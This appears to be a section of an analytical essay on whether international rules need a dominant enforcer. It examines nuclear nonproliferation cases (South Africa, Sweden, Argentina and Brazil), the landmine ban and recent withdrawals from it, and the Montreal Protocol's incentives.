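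Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and little to threaten it with, so it needed Western governments to act. On 10 August Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, sent the White House a draft reply, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), which the National Security Archive has published. In it, American officials wrote that the two powers shared "a special responsibility" for preventing new nuclear states. They said they had no evidence that South Africa was preparing a test, and asked for the site's coordinates and size. The United States seems already to have had similar satellite images, but perhaps nobody had recognised what they showed.

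When American officials asked the South African government to explain itself, it replied that its programme was for peaceful purposes, which reminded the officials of what India had said in 1974. By 14 August the U.S. Department of State (1977) had independent information that gave the Soviet claim "a substantial basis". The next day Carter told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet reports, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.

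Britain coordinated its response with Washington, but the Soviet accusation complicated matters because it came just before an anti-apartheid conference in Lagos. NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023) describes a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied the allegations. Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) reports that Carter called on South Africa at a press conference on 23 August to accept international safeguards and stop trying to develop an explosive device.

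South Africa did not carry out the test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, concludes that collaboration between the superpowers prevented it. But according to later South African accounts, the country did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned a trial without the uranium core. It later built nuclear weapons in secret and eventually gave them up. The pressure probably kept South Africa from revealing its programme but did not end it.

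### Whether one hegemon was necessary

The treaty's origins contradict the crudest form of hegemonic stability theory, in which order requires a single dominant state, because two rivals created the rule and pressed others to obey it. But they did not contribute equally. The historian Jonathan Hunt, quoted by Gibbons and Herzog, calls the Soviet role "nonetheless secondary" because the effort relied on Washington's relationships and influence around the world. Gheorghe's theory also holds that one enforcer is more effective than two, though her evidence for the period of American dominance is one new nuclear state and one that disarmed.

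Moscow did the most to prevent proliferation in places where Washington had little influence. It encouraged its Warsaw Pact allies to join the NPT and put some pressure on Romania, which it suspected of wanting a bomb. It also pushed Egypt to sign in 1968 and North Korea to join in 1985, though its success with North Korea did not last.

Gibbons and Herzog also credit Moscow with not interfering when Washington coerced South Korea and Taiwan. Moscow's restraint there deserves less weight, because these anti-communist governments were unlikely to turn to the Soviet Union for help. Soviet cooperation mattered more with Moscow's own clients, because Moscow could have armed them and American sanctions could hardly have prevented it. The treaty's success may have required American pressure, but it also depended on Soviet consent.

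Restraint was no more voluntary for the coerced states with two enforcers than it would have been with one. The best evidence of free cooperation here is how the superpowers worked with each other, since no stronger state made them share intelligence about South Africa or restrain their own allies. However, the rule protected their privileged position, so they could agree on it more easily than on limits to their own power.

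### Joint enforcement among three powers

Gibbons and Herzog expect joint enforcement to weaken in a multipolar world because more governments have to agree and they are less certain of one another's intentions. These governments may also compete for influence by offering smaller states nuclear technology, arms or trade with fewer conditions. Russia, for example, has financed nuclear power plants in Egypt and Belarus, although neither country has the Additional Protocol in force.

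The number of powers is only part of the explanation. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, writes in the *Fletcher Forum* that China kept the Security Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT for three years, until North Korea's first nuclear test. This was before the shift towards multipolarity, which Gibbons and Herzog think began in the late 2000s. In 2015, well into that shift, Russia and China joined the United States and European governments in the nuclear agreement with Iran, which held until the United States withdrew.

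Worsening relations may explain more. Gibbons (2021) finds that Russia continued to cooperate with the United States after the Cold War until its incursion into Ukraine in 2014. But in 2012 Russia had already challenged an IAEA plan to improve inspections, although it had previously supported the plan and the new process would not have applied to Russia.

A multipolar world might also make the rules fairer by giving smaller states more influence. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, more states might then comply willingly, leaving fewer to coerce. So far, disputes over fairness have divided the NPT's members. Many non-nuclear states supported a separate treaty banning all nuclear weapons, which entered into force in 2021, but the five recognised nuclear powers reject it.

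Cooperation had deteriorated badly by January 2026, as Ariel Petrovics (2026) describes in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. Russia helped negotiate the Iran agreement and supported UN sanctions on North Korea, but it now relies on arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine and opposes American pressure on them. China has called for sanctions relief for North Korea since 2018 and now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. Washington's withdrawal from the Iran agreement and its bombing of Iran have also given Russia and China reasons to distrust the United States.

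Petrovics argues that cooperation would still benefit the United States, Russia and China. If it fails, American allies close to Russia and China may build their own bombs. Sanctions also do more damage when several large economies impose them, because the target has fewer other countries to trade with. Before New START expired, Petrovics urged Washington to accept Russia's offer to extend it for a year and to open three-way talks on limiting arsenals.

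Russia still says it does not want Iran to leave the NPT, so it seems to have some interest in the treaty's survival. But it is less willing to enforce the treaty than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union pressed North Korea to join, while Russia, according to the Quincy Institute brief, now refuses to use its economic and political ties with North Korea and Iran to bring about nuclear negotiations.

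## Cases where American pressure was weak or absent

Several states that Washington could not easily pressure still stopped working toward nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if American enforcement accounts for most restraint. Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance, Argentina and Brazil refused to join the NPT for more than twenty years, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. In 1997, more than a hundred governments also signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States wanted to keep. The United States had some influence in all of these cases, but how much varied widely.

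### Sweden's long postponement

Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme, and because it was neutral, Washington had no defence treaty it could threaten to end. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, traces the programme to August 1945, a couple of weeks after Hiroshima, when military leaders asked a new defence research agency to study the atomic bomb. From 1949 the agency worked with a state-controlled company whose civilian reactors would also produce plutonium for bombs. The company chose heavy-water reactors fuelled with natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself, because American export controls made it hard to import uranium for weapons. By 1955 the agency had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had plutonium, and its scientists planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons.

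Sweden's public argument over nuclear weapons began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief called for them to repel an invasion. The Conservatives soon agreed. The governing Social Democrats split, and the party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied physics and at first favoured the weapon, persuaded his party in 1956 to postpone a decision. Two years later parliament paid for research into protection against nuclear attack instead of a weapons programme. The protection research was partly a cover, and the research agency went on studying bomb designs and costs.

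Delay helped the opponents of a Swedish bomb. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported building one and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, 17 percent were in favour and 69 percent were against. The armed forces also lost enthusiasm, because the army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. When Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, it still lacked a reprocessing plant, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system.

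The United States had more influence over Sweden's nuclear decisions than the country's neutrality suggests. In the late 1950s it cut the price of enriched uranium, which buyers had to promise not to use for weapons. Reactors that burn enriched uranium became cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design, and their spent fuel is a poorer source of bomb material. Sweden also obtained permission to buy and build American missiles, which gave Washington something to withhold. By 1960 the American government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb.

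The effect of American protection is harder to assess. A National Security Council paper of April 1960 said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this. Swedish commanders nevertheless came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, which made it easier for them and the Conservatives to give up the idea of a Swedish bomb. The United States thus got some of the benefit of extended deterrence without promising to defend Sweden.

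Cole records in *Atomic Bombast* that Sweden bought reactor fuel and small quantities of weapons-grade plutonium from abroad, which suggests that its nuclear programme was never fully independent. He also treats the programme's outcome as the product of many decisions, which makes it difficult to attribute to a single cause.

On the four tests, Sweden is a mixed case that leans towards free cooperation. Part of its leadership wanted the bomb. American pressure was real, but it worked mostly through prices and access to technology, and Erlander's first doubts came before Washington had a firm policy. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's handling of the debate. Erlander told Washington in 1963 that Sweden's restraint depended on West Germany's. That restraint lasted through bad relations with the United States, including a period in the early 1970s when a quarrel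 over Vietnam left Washington without an ambassador in Stockholm. Around 2000, while Sweden prepared for wider international inspections, its nuclear inspectorate asked a historian to investigate the old weapons research, which a government that still wanted the option would have had little reason to do. The investigation led to Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*.

Sweden would be a clearer test case if American uranium had stayed expensive. It might then have built up a plutonium supply for civilian reasons, which could have given a later government a much shorter route to a bomb.

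### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for influence in South America, and military governments ruled both for much of the 1970s. Both called the NPT discriminatory because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Carter administration pressed Brazil and West Germany to cancel the deal, but they refused. A 1978 American law then cut off nuclear fuel to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear work.

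The pressure backfired at first. Argentina and Brazil both built enrichment plants outside international inspection. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. The Brazilian air force had also dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked suited to a nuclear test. Both governments were acquiring the means to build a bomb, though it is uncertain whether either ever decided to build one.

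Argentina and Brazil eased their rivalry before they changed their nuclear policies. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, while generals still governed both countries. Both resented American export controls. Each told the other about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly. After civilians took office, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil declared in 1985 that their programmes were peaceful, and later visited each other's enrichment sites.

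In 1990 Fernando Collor, Sarney's successor, went to Cachimbo and threw a symbolic shovel of lime into the shaft. Brazil and Argentina renounced nuclear explosives the following year and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that both kept the promise. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Each country also reports its nuclear material to the agency, which compares the figures with what the inspectors find. If either country cheated, the other would probably be among the first to know. A further agreement in December 1991 brought in the IAEA, which reaches its own conclusions.

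Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so the treaty cannot have caused restraint that had begun several years earlier. Outside pressure does help explain why they joined. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that hold-outs could evade the superpowers during the Cold War, and that its end gave the United States the incentive and the means to press harder. President Carlos Menem, who took Argentina into the treaty, wanted close relations with Washington. Both governments needed foreign credit and advanced technology, and exporters were tightening their conditions. West Germany announced in 1990 that it would require its nuclear customers to accept full inspections.

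American influence was present, but its timing makes it a poor explanation for why Argentina and Brazil turned away from nuclear weapons. The threats of the 1970s failed, the two countries began to reassure each other during the 1980s, and the American rewards of the 1990s mostly came afterwards. Restraint has also lasted through disagreements with Washington. Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol, continues to enrich uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, but it has not resumed work that points to a bomb.

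Argentina and Brazil are the best example of conditional restraint in the nuclear record, because each held back on the condition that the other did, and together they set up inspections to verify it. But theirs was also an easy case, since they had not fought each other in a war since 1852 and neither faced a nuclear-armed enemy nearby. India and Pakistan, which had fought several recent wars, would have needed far more reassurance.

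### South Africa dismantles six bombs

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It did not test a device at the site that the superpowers exposed in 1977, but it went on to build six bombs and part of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered them destroyed, and technicians took them apart in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament only in March 1993, when inspectors could check what remained.

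The security explanation starts with Angola, where South African troops had been fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces. An agreement in December 1988 provided for the Cubans to leave and for neighbouring Namibia to become independent, and the Soviet Union was also retreating from Africa. De Klerk cited this improvement in security as his main reason for giving up the bombs, and the timing is consistent with that. The plan for using the bombs also depended on the Cold War. If South Africa faced defeat, it would first reveal its weapons privately to Western governments, especially the United States, and then test one openly if they still did not help. This threat had little value once the Soviet danger had gone.

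Another explanation is that de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. The bombs had become an obstacle to trade, loans and diplomatic recognition, all of which he needed for his wider reforms. A less flattering explanation is that white leaders did not want the African National Congress, which was likely to govern soon, to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk lifted the ban on the organisation in the same month that he formally ordered the weapons' dismantlement, which gives this explanation some support, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. He could have held all of these motives and acted in the same way.

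The United States has a role in each explanation for why South Africa gave up its bombs. By mediating the Angolan settlement, American diplomats helped make South Africa safer and the bombs less useful. American sanctions contributed to the isolation that de Klerk wanted to end, although Congress had imposed them mainly because of apartheid. President George H. W. Bush lifted most of them on the day South Africa joined the NPT. Lifting them rewarded political reform, but South Africa seems to have given up the bombs partly because they also stood in the way of a return to normal relations.

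South Africa clearly wanted the weapon and faced heavy pressure, but no specific American threat explains its decision to disarm. The last of the four tests favours free cooperation. After 1994 the new governments kept about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and repeatedly refused American requests to give it up. They did not build a bomb, although they had enough material for several and were willing to defy Washington over it.

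### Open economies, norms and the treaty itself

*Nuclear Logics* (2007), by the political scientist Etel Solingen, offers an explanation for some of these cases. It compares East Asia with the Middle East and argues that a government's plan for staying in power shapes its nuclear policy. Leaders who rely on exports, foreign investment and growth avoid a bomb because it would alarm neighbours, investors and trading partners. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist feeling are harmed less by defying other countries, and may even gain support at home. By this argument, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had strong internal reasons for restraint, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea had few.

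Menem's Argentina and de Klerk's South Africa fit Solingen's account well. The beginning of the Argentine and Brazilian reconciliation fits less well, because Alfonsín and Sarney had opened their economies only a little. A larger problem with using her theory against the enforcement claim is that the United States was at the centre of the world economy these governments wanted to join. Miller's research on sanctions finds that dependence on American trade and aid discouraged nuclear programmes. A finance minister who fears losing investors and one who fears American sanctions may give a president the same advice. Solingen's theory explains why some governments had more to lose from punishment, so it complements the enforcement claim at least as much as it competes with it.

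Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which covers Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany, gives more weight to ideas. It borrows three mechanisms from social psychology. A government may be persuaded that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. It may still want a bomb but conform to win approval and avoid disapproval. Or it may identify with a state it admires and copy that state's preferences. Only persuasion is likely to last once other states stop paying attention. Erlander's change of mind and the collapse of Swedish public support look like persuasion, although budgets and American uranium also encouraged restraint. Identification is more ambiguous as evidence of free cooperation, because the admired state may be the United States.

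Joining the NPT might itself restrain a government. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, which reduce uncertainty about others' conduct and make cheating riskier. But some members may have joined because they never wanted a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had found less proliferation among treaty members and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar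 on this and other measures, so that membership was the main remaining difference. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

If those yearly chances stayed constant for a decade, about half of non-members would pursue a bomb in that time, compared with about 11 percent of members. This estimate depends on whether the model captures how much each government wanted a bomb, which governments have good reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that an unmeasured factor would need quite a strong effect to reverse the direction of their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect, because governments did not join at random.

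A member may hold back because it trusts its neighbours' promises or because it fears punishment. The 1.14 percent includes both, so even a perfect estimate would not separate free cooperation from enforcement.

### A ban made without the United States

The landmine ban better separates the effects of American enforcement from those of free cooperation, because the United States did not join it. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and can kill civilians decades after a war. Talks under an existing weapons convention required every participant's consent and produced only limited restrictions in May 1996. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted the text, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and South Africa provided the chairman. The International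 Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations founded in 1992, supplied evidence and public pressure and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

President Bill Clinton had championed a ban on antipersonnel mines early on, but his negotiators wanted an exception for South Korea and a long delay before some duties took effect. The other governments refused and adopted the Mine Ban Treaty without the United States in September 1997. That December, 122 countries signed it, though no great power threatened those who stayed out. The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines, and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years.

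Members have kept most of the landmine treaty's terms. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines, and that 32 have cleared all the mined land they knew of. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by well over a decade, and nobody punished them. Clearance has also been slow. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 26 of the 32 members with clearance deadlines still running have been at work for twenty years or more. Both organisations helped to create the treaty and want it to succeed, but they publish its failures in detail.

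The rule also seems to have influenced states that rejected it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Nobody forced this restraint on Washington, but the treaty cannot explain all of it, because the American export ban dates from 1992, five years before the treaty. The United States also paid more than any other country to clear mines abroad, so it supported the treaty's aims financially while refusing its obligations.

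Much of the restraint required little sacrifice. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and both Koreas stayed out of the treaty, so most of the states with the largest armies or the most dangerous borders never accepted its rule. Some members were in what Keohane calls harmony from the start, because their existing policies already fit the treaty. Countries that destroyed large stocks had to make a real adjustment, but they did so in the calm years after the Cold War.

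### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended that calm, and Russian forces have used antipersonnel mines extensively there. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, saying that threats to NATO countries near Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, although he said his country faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic states became the first countries to leave the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

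According to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish government argued that keeping humanitarian limits against an enemy without them created a dangerous imbalance. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of parliament's defence committee, said a war would bring mines to Polish soil in any case, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. But Russia had never belonged to the treaty, and Finland and Poland both joined in 2012 knowing that it kept millions of mines. They had not made their promise conditional on Russian restraint. They changed their position because they came to think they were more likely to need the weapon.

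Military need alone does not explain the timing of the Baltic withdrawals from the Ottawa mine ban treaty. In January 2024, almost two years into the war in Ukraine, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving because other weapons worked better. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told parliament that there was no current need to withdraw. Three months later both governments had decided to leave. Donald Trump had returned to office in between, and doubts about American protection may have contributed, although the ministers' statement cites only the threat from Russia and Belarus. If those doubts mattered, the Baltic states' restraint had always rested partly on American protection, even though the United States never joined the treaty. Finland fits this explanation poorly because it accepted the ban eleven years before it entered NATO.

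Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it would suspend the treaty instead, but the other members say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that some are 3D-printed and dropped by drones. In December 2025 the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, and Abramson notes that several Latin American states and New Zealand found the final report's wording too weak. No government proposed sanctions on a country preparing to resist Russia.

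Washington encouraged the move away from the ban. In November 2024 it announced it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled a policy that had confined American use of them to the Korean peninsula. American-made mines then appeared near Shiraz during the war with Iran. The New Republic's *Karoline Leavitt Refuses to Say if Trump Put Land Mines in Iran* reports that the White House declined to comment. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* thought photographs of the mines showed anti-tank mines and saw no antipersonnel mines, though the same American system can scatter both.

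Not every threatened state left the treaty. Of the eight members that had a land border with Russia, five left and Ukraine broke the rules, but Norway stayed, as did Belarus, which is Russia's ally. Norway belongs to NATO, but its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and it had helped to create the ban.

Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during a war, after years of citing its security situation as a reason to stay out. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as an example to other countries. The case is weaker as a counterexample because Lebanon says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines. It is mainly a victim of them, with at least 15 square kilometres still mined at the end of 2024, and membership strengthens its claim to help with clearance.

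### Restraint under worsening security

The withdrawals suggest that free cooperation partly breaks down when security worsens. The treaty lost five of its 166 members, all of them states that expected they might have to fight Russia. Most of the 161 that stayed were far from the danger and had little reason to leave. The ban was therefore weakest among the states where it would have done the most good.

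The same five states belong to the NPT and, despite the same fear of Russia, have not left it or begun to build a bomb. This is weak evidence that enforced restraint holds better, because buying mines and building a bomb are hardly comparable. A government can buy mines within months and its allies will forgive it, whereas a bomb would take years and the country could lose its protector before the weapon was ready.

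A fairer comparison is with states under American nuclear pressure whose own security deteriorated. South Korea started its weapons programme after Nixon withdrew a division, and Taiwan built a secret plutonium facility after losing its defence treaty. Iran went far beyond its enrichment limits after the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement. Enforcement later stopped South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the mine treaty's members could not stop Finland or Poland from leaving. Yet in each case restraint had weakened when Washington reduced its protection or broke its promise. For allies, losing American protection is a large part of what makes their security worse, so enforcement tends to weaken when they most want the weapon.

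Freely chosen nuclear restraint has rarely faced a comparable strain. Argentina and Brazil have lived in a peaceful region since 1991, and South Africa has no powerful enemy nearby. Sweden now comes closest to testing it. Because of Russia, Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and formally gained the protection its commanders had once only assumed. In the *Spectator*, Wennstrom describes a renewed Swedish debate over relying on French or British nuclear weapons, sharing an arsenal with the other Nordic countries, or reviving the national programme, which he favours. The most popular option is still to rely on another country's weapons.

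## The ozone agreement

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined it, which is not true of the NPT or the landmine ban. The United States pushed hard for the protocol, which suggests a success for hegemonic leadership, but other governments later supplied much of what sustained it, including one important part that Washington at first opposed.

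The main chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists developed as refrigerants around 1930. They are stable, nonflammable and not poisonous, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams, solvents and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability lets CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating chain of reactions. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs survive for more than a century, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

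### From the aerosol ban to London

American consumers reacted before their government did, quickly cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent. The country had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

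Most European governments preferred voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, strongly influenced British policy. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalls that company executives often served on European delegations. His own team once found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and therefore not a neutral source, but Sunstein cites separate research on the British government's closeness to ICI.

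In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to unspecified "appropriate measures" but not to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Sunstein thinks this "ozone hole" transformed the negotiations because it caught the public's imagination. Benedick gives it less weight, since most scientists still considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Firm proof that CFCs were responsible came only after governments had signed the protocol. The hole may have affected the politics more than the scientific case, since the public could be alarmed before scientists were sure of the cause.

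Twenty-four countries signed the protocol in Montreal in September 1987. Industrialised members promised to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. They also promised to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years. In London in June 1990, members agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000 and to create a fund for poorer countries. They later brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

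The treaty made it unusually easy to speed up the cuts in chemicals already on the list. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that two-thirds of the members can vote to do so, and that the new dates bind every member, including those that voted against them.

### Four kinds of American influence

The United States influenced the treaty by acting first, threatening other countries' exports and bargaining hard. The position of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, added to that influence.

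The American aerosol ban did little by itself to change European policy. For several years, its main result was that Europe overtook the United States as a source of CFC emissions. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. The following year, the United States began to support a worldwide aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they had already made the change, but Europe refused.

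The import threat came partly from the State Department and partly from Congress. A November 1986 department paper, released with Benedick (1987), *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, proposed restricting trade between members and non-members to give governments a reason to join. It said this would also protect American industry from unfair competition. In Congress, bills in 1987 called for American cuts of up to 95 percent, and some would have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. Japan, whose electronics makers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, had reason to take the threat seriously. But Congress never passed those bills, so their effect on other governments is hard to measure.

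The evidence is better that American bargaining had an effect. Washington first sought cuts of up to 95 percent and sent ambassadors to lobby foreign governments. When talks in Vienna ended with little progress in February 1987, the American delegation accused some participants of putting short-term profits ahead of future generations, as Kamm reported for the *New York Times*. By that June the European Community had proposed a freeze and a 20 percent cut, and had agreed to consider a further 30 percent. Edward Parson, the policy scholar whose history Sunstein relies on, thinks the most important cause of the final 50 percent cut was the extreme American position and the officials who held to it.

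The Reagan administration nearly abandoned this position. The Interior Department and the White House science office opposed deep cuts, and some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong controls. The president's economic advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, and Reagan personally decided to keep the original position. During the dispute, West Germany and Japan asked whether American policy was changing, and said that earlier American representations had led them to rethink their own policies. Benedick reported this in a memo meant to persuade his superiors that American leadership mattered, so he had a reason to stress American influence, but he was describing recent conversations that colleagues could check.

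Domestic law also pushed Washington towards a treaty. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. State Department officials feared that the EPA would restrict American companies while their foreign competitors carried on. They wanted a treaty partly to put everyone under the same rules.

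DuPont and the rest of the American industry reached the same conclusion, and their trade association accepted international limits in September 1986. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes, but DeSombre finds no evidence for this. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so they were worth developing only if the law required customers to switch. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs, then announced three weeks later, in March 1988, that it would stop as substitutes became available.

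DuPont's change of position owed a good deal to American regulation and to the treaty talks. The change made the treaty easier for Washington to support and showed ICI that there might be a market for substitutes. By 1990 the European Community was itself asking for a clear timetable to eliminate CFCs.

### What the United States stood to gain

The EPA estimated, in 1985 dollars, what cutting CFCs would be worth to the United States alone. The economist Scott Barrett reports the figures in *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein bases his argument on them.

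| | No controls | United States acts alone | All countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefit | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for every dollar it spent, even if no other country had acted. It was like the state in the earlier cost-sharing example that gained by paying the whole bill. Such a state needs no threats or rewards to comply, because breaking the rule would only hurt it. Sunstein concludes that ozone was never a Prisoners' Dilemma for the United States.

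Washington still wanted a treaty because, by the same figures, cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans at no extra cost to them. American action alone would mainly have delayed ozone loss, since the loss expected by 2100 was almost the same with it as without it.

The EPA's dollar amounts are very uncertain. They include lives saved as late as 2165 and give distant benefits unusually heavy weight. Sunstein also gives rough figures for the whole world, based on a Canadian study of the years 1987 to 2060, which put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion. The EPA's estimate of the benefits to the United States alone is about three times that worldwide figure. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so neither disproves the other, but the gap shows how much the results depend on assumptions. The case for acting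 alone would hold even if the EPA had overstated the benefit fiftyfold, because the benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

It is less certain that such figures determined American policy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's total costs and benefits do not always determine its government's actions. The aerosol ban, which came nine years before the economic advisers' study, supports this objection, but the study seems to have influenced the 1987 decision.

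Several other countries, including Canada, Norway and Sweden, also chose to act while the science was uncertain, and many cut their emissions earlier and further than the protocol required. Some of this was probably free cooperation, but Sunstein cautions that these countries may have cut early because they expected binding rules. Governments that expected smaller benefits, or had larger industries to protect, still needed some reason to join.

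### How the trade ban made joining pay

The treaty gave countries a reason to join by limiting trade with those that stayed outside. Members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later, they also could not export the chemicals to non-members or import products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes Barrett's view that each country that joined shrank the market left to the rest, until almost everyone had to join.

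In a simple example, a country outside the treaty saves 4 by not cutting its CFCs but loses 1 in trade for each country that belongs. If three countries belong, the outsider loses 3, which is less than it saves, so it stays out. If four belong, it breaks even. If five belong, it loses 5 and is better off joining. Each new member then increases the loss for the countries still outside.

The first country to join has no such incentive, because it bears the full cost of cutting and would lose no trade by staying out. The two stable outcomes are then that every country joins or none does. According to lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), Barrett's own model makes starting even harder, because members also lose trade with outsiders. Suppose there are ten countries and the other numbers stay the same. With six others in, joining costs 7 (4 for the cuts and 3 for lost trade with the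 remaining outsiders), while staying out costs 6. With seven others in, joining costs 6 and staying out costs 7, so the tipping point rises from five to seven.

American leadership probably mattered most in bringing the protocol into effect, which required ratification by at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption. According to the State Department paper of 1986, the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 percent of production and consumption. Once they agreed, most other countries faced a large bloc of members from the first day. Every member then helped to enforce the rule by refusing to trade with outsiders. This form of enforcement does not require a hegemon, which fits Keohane's claim that rules are easier to maintain than to create.

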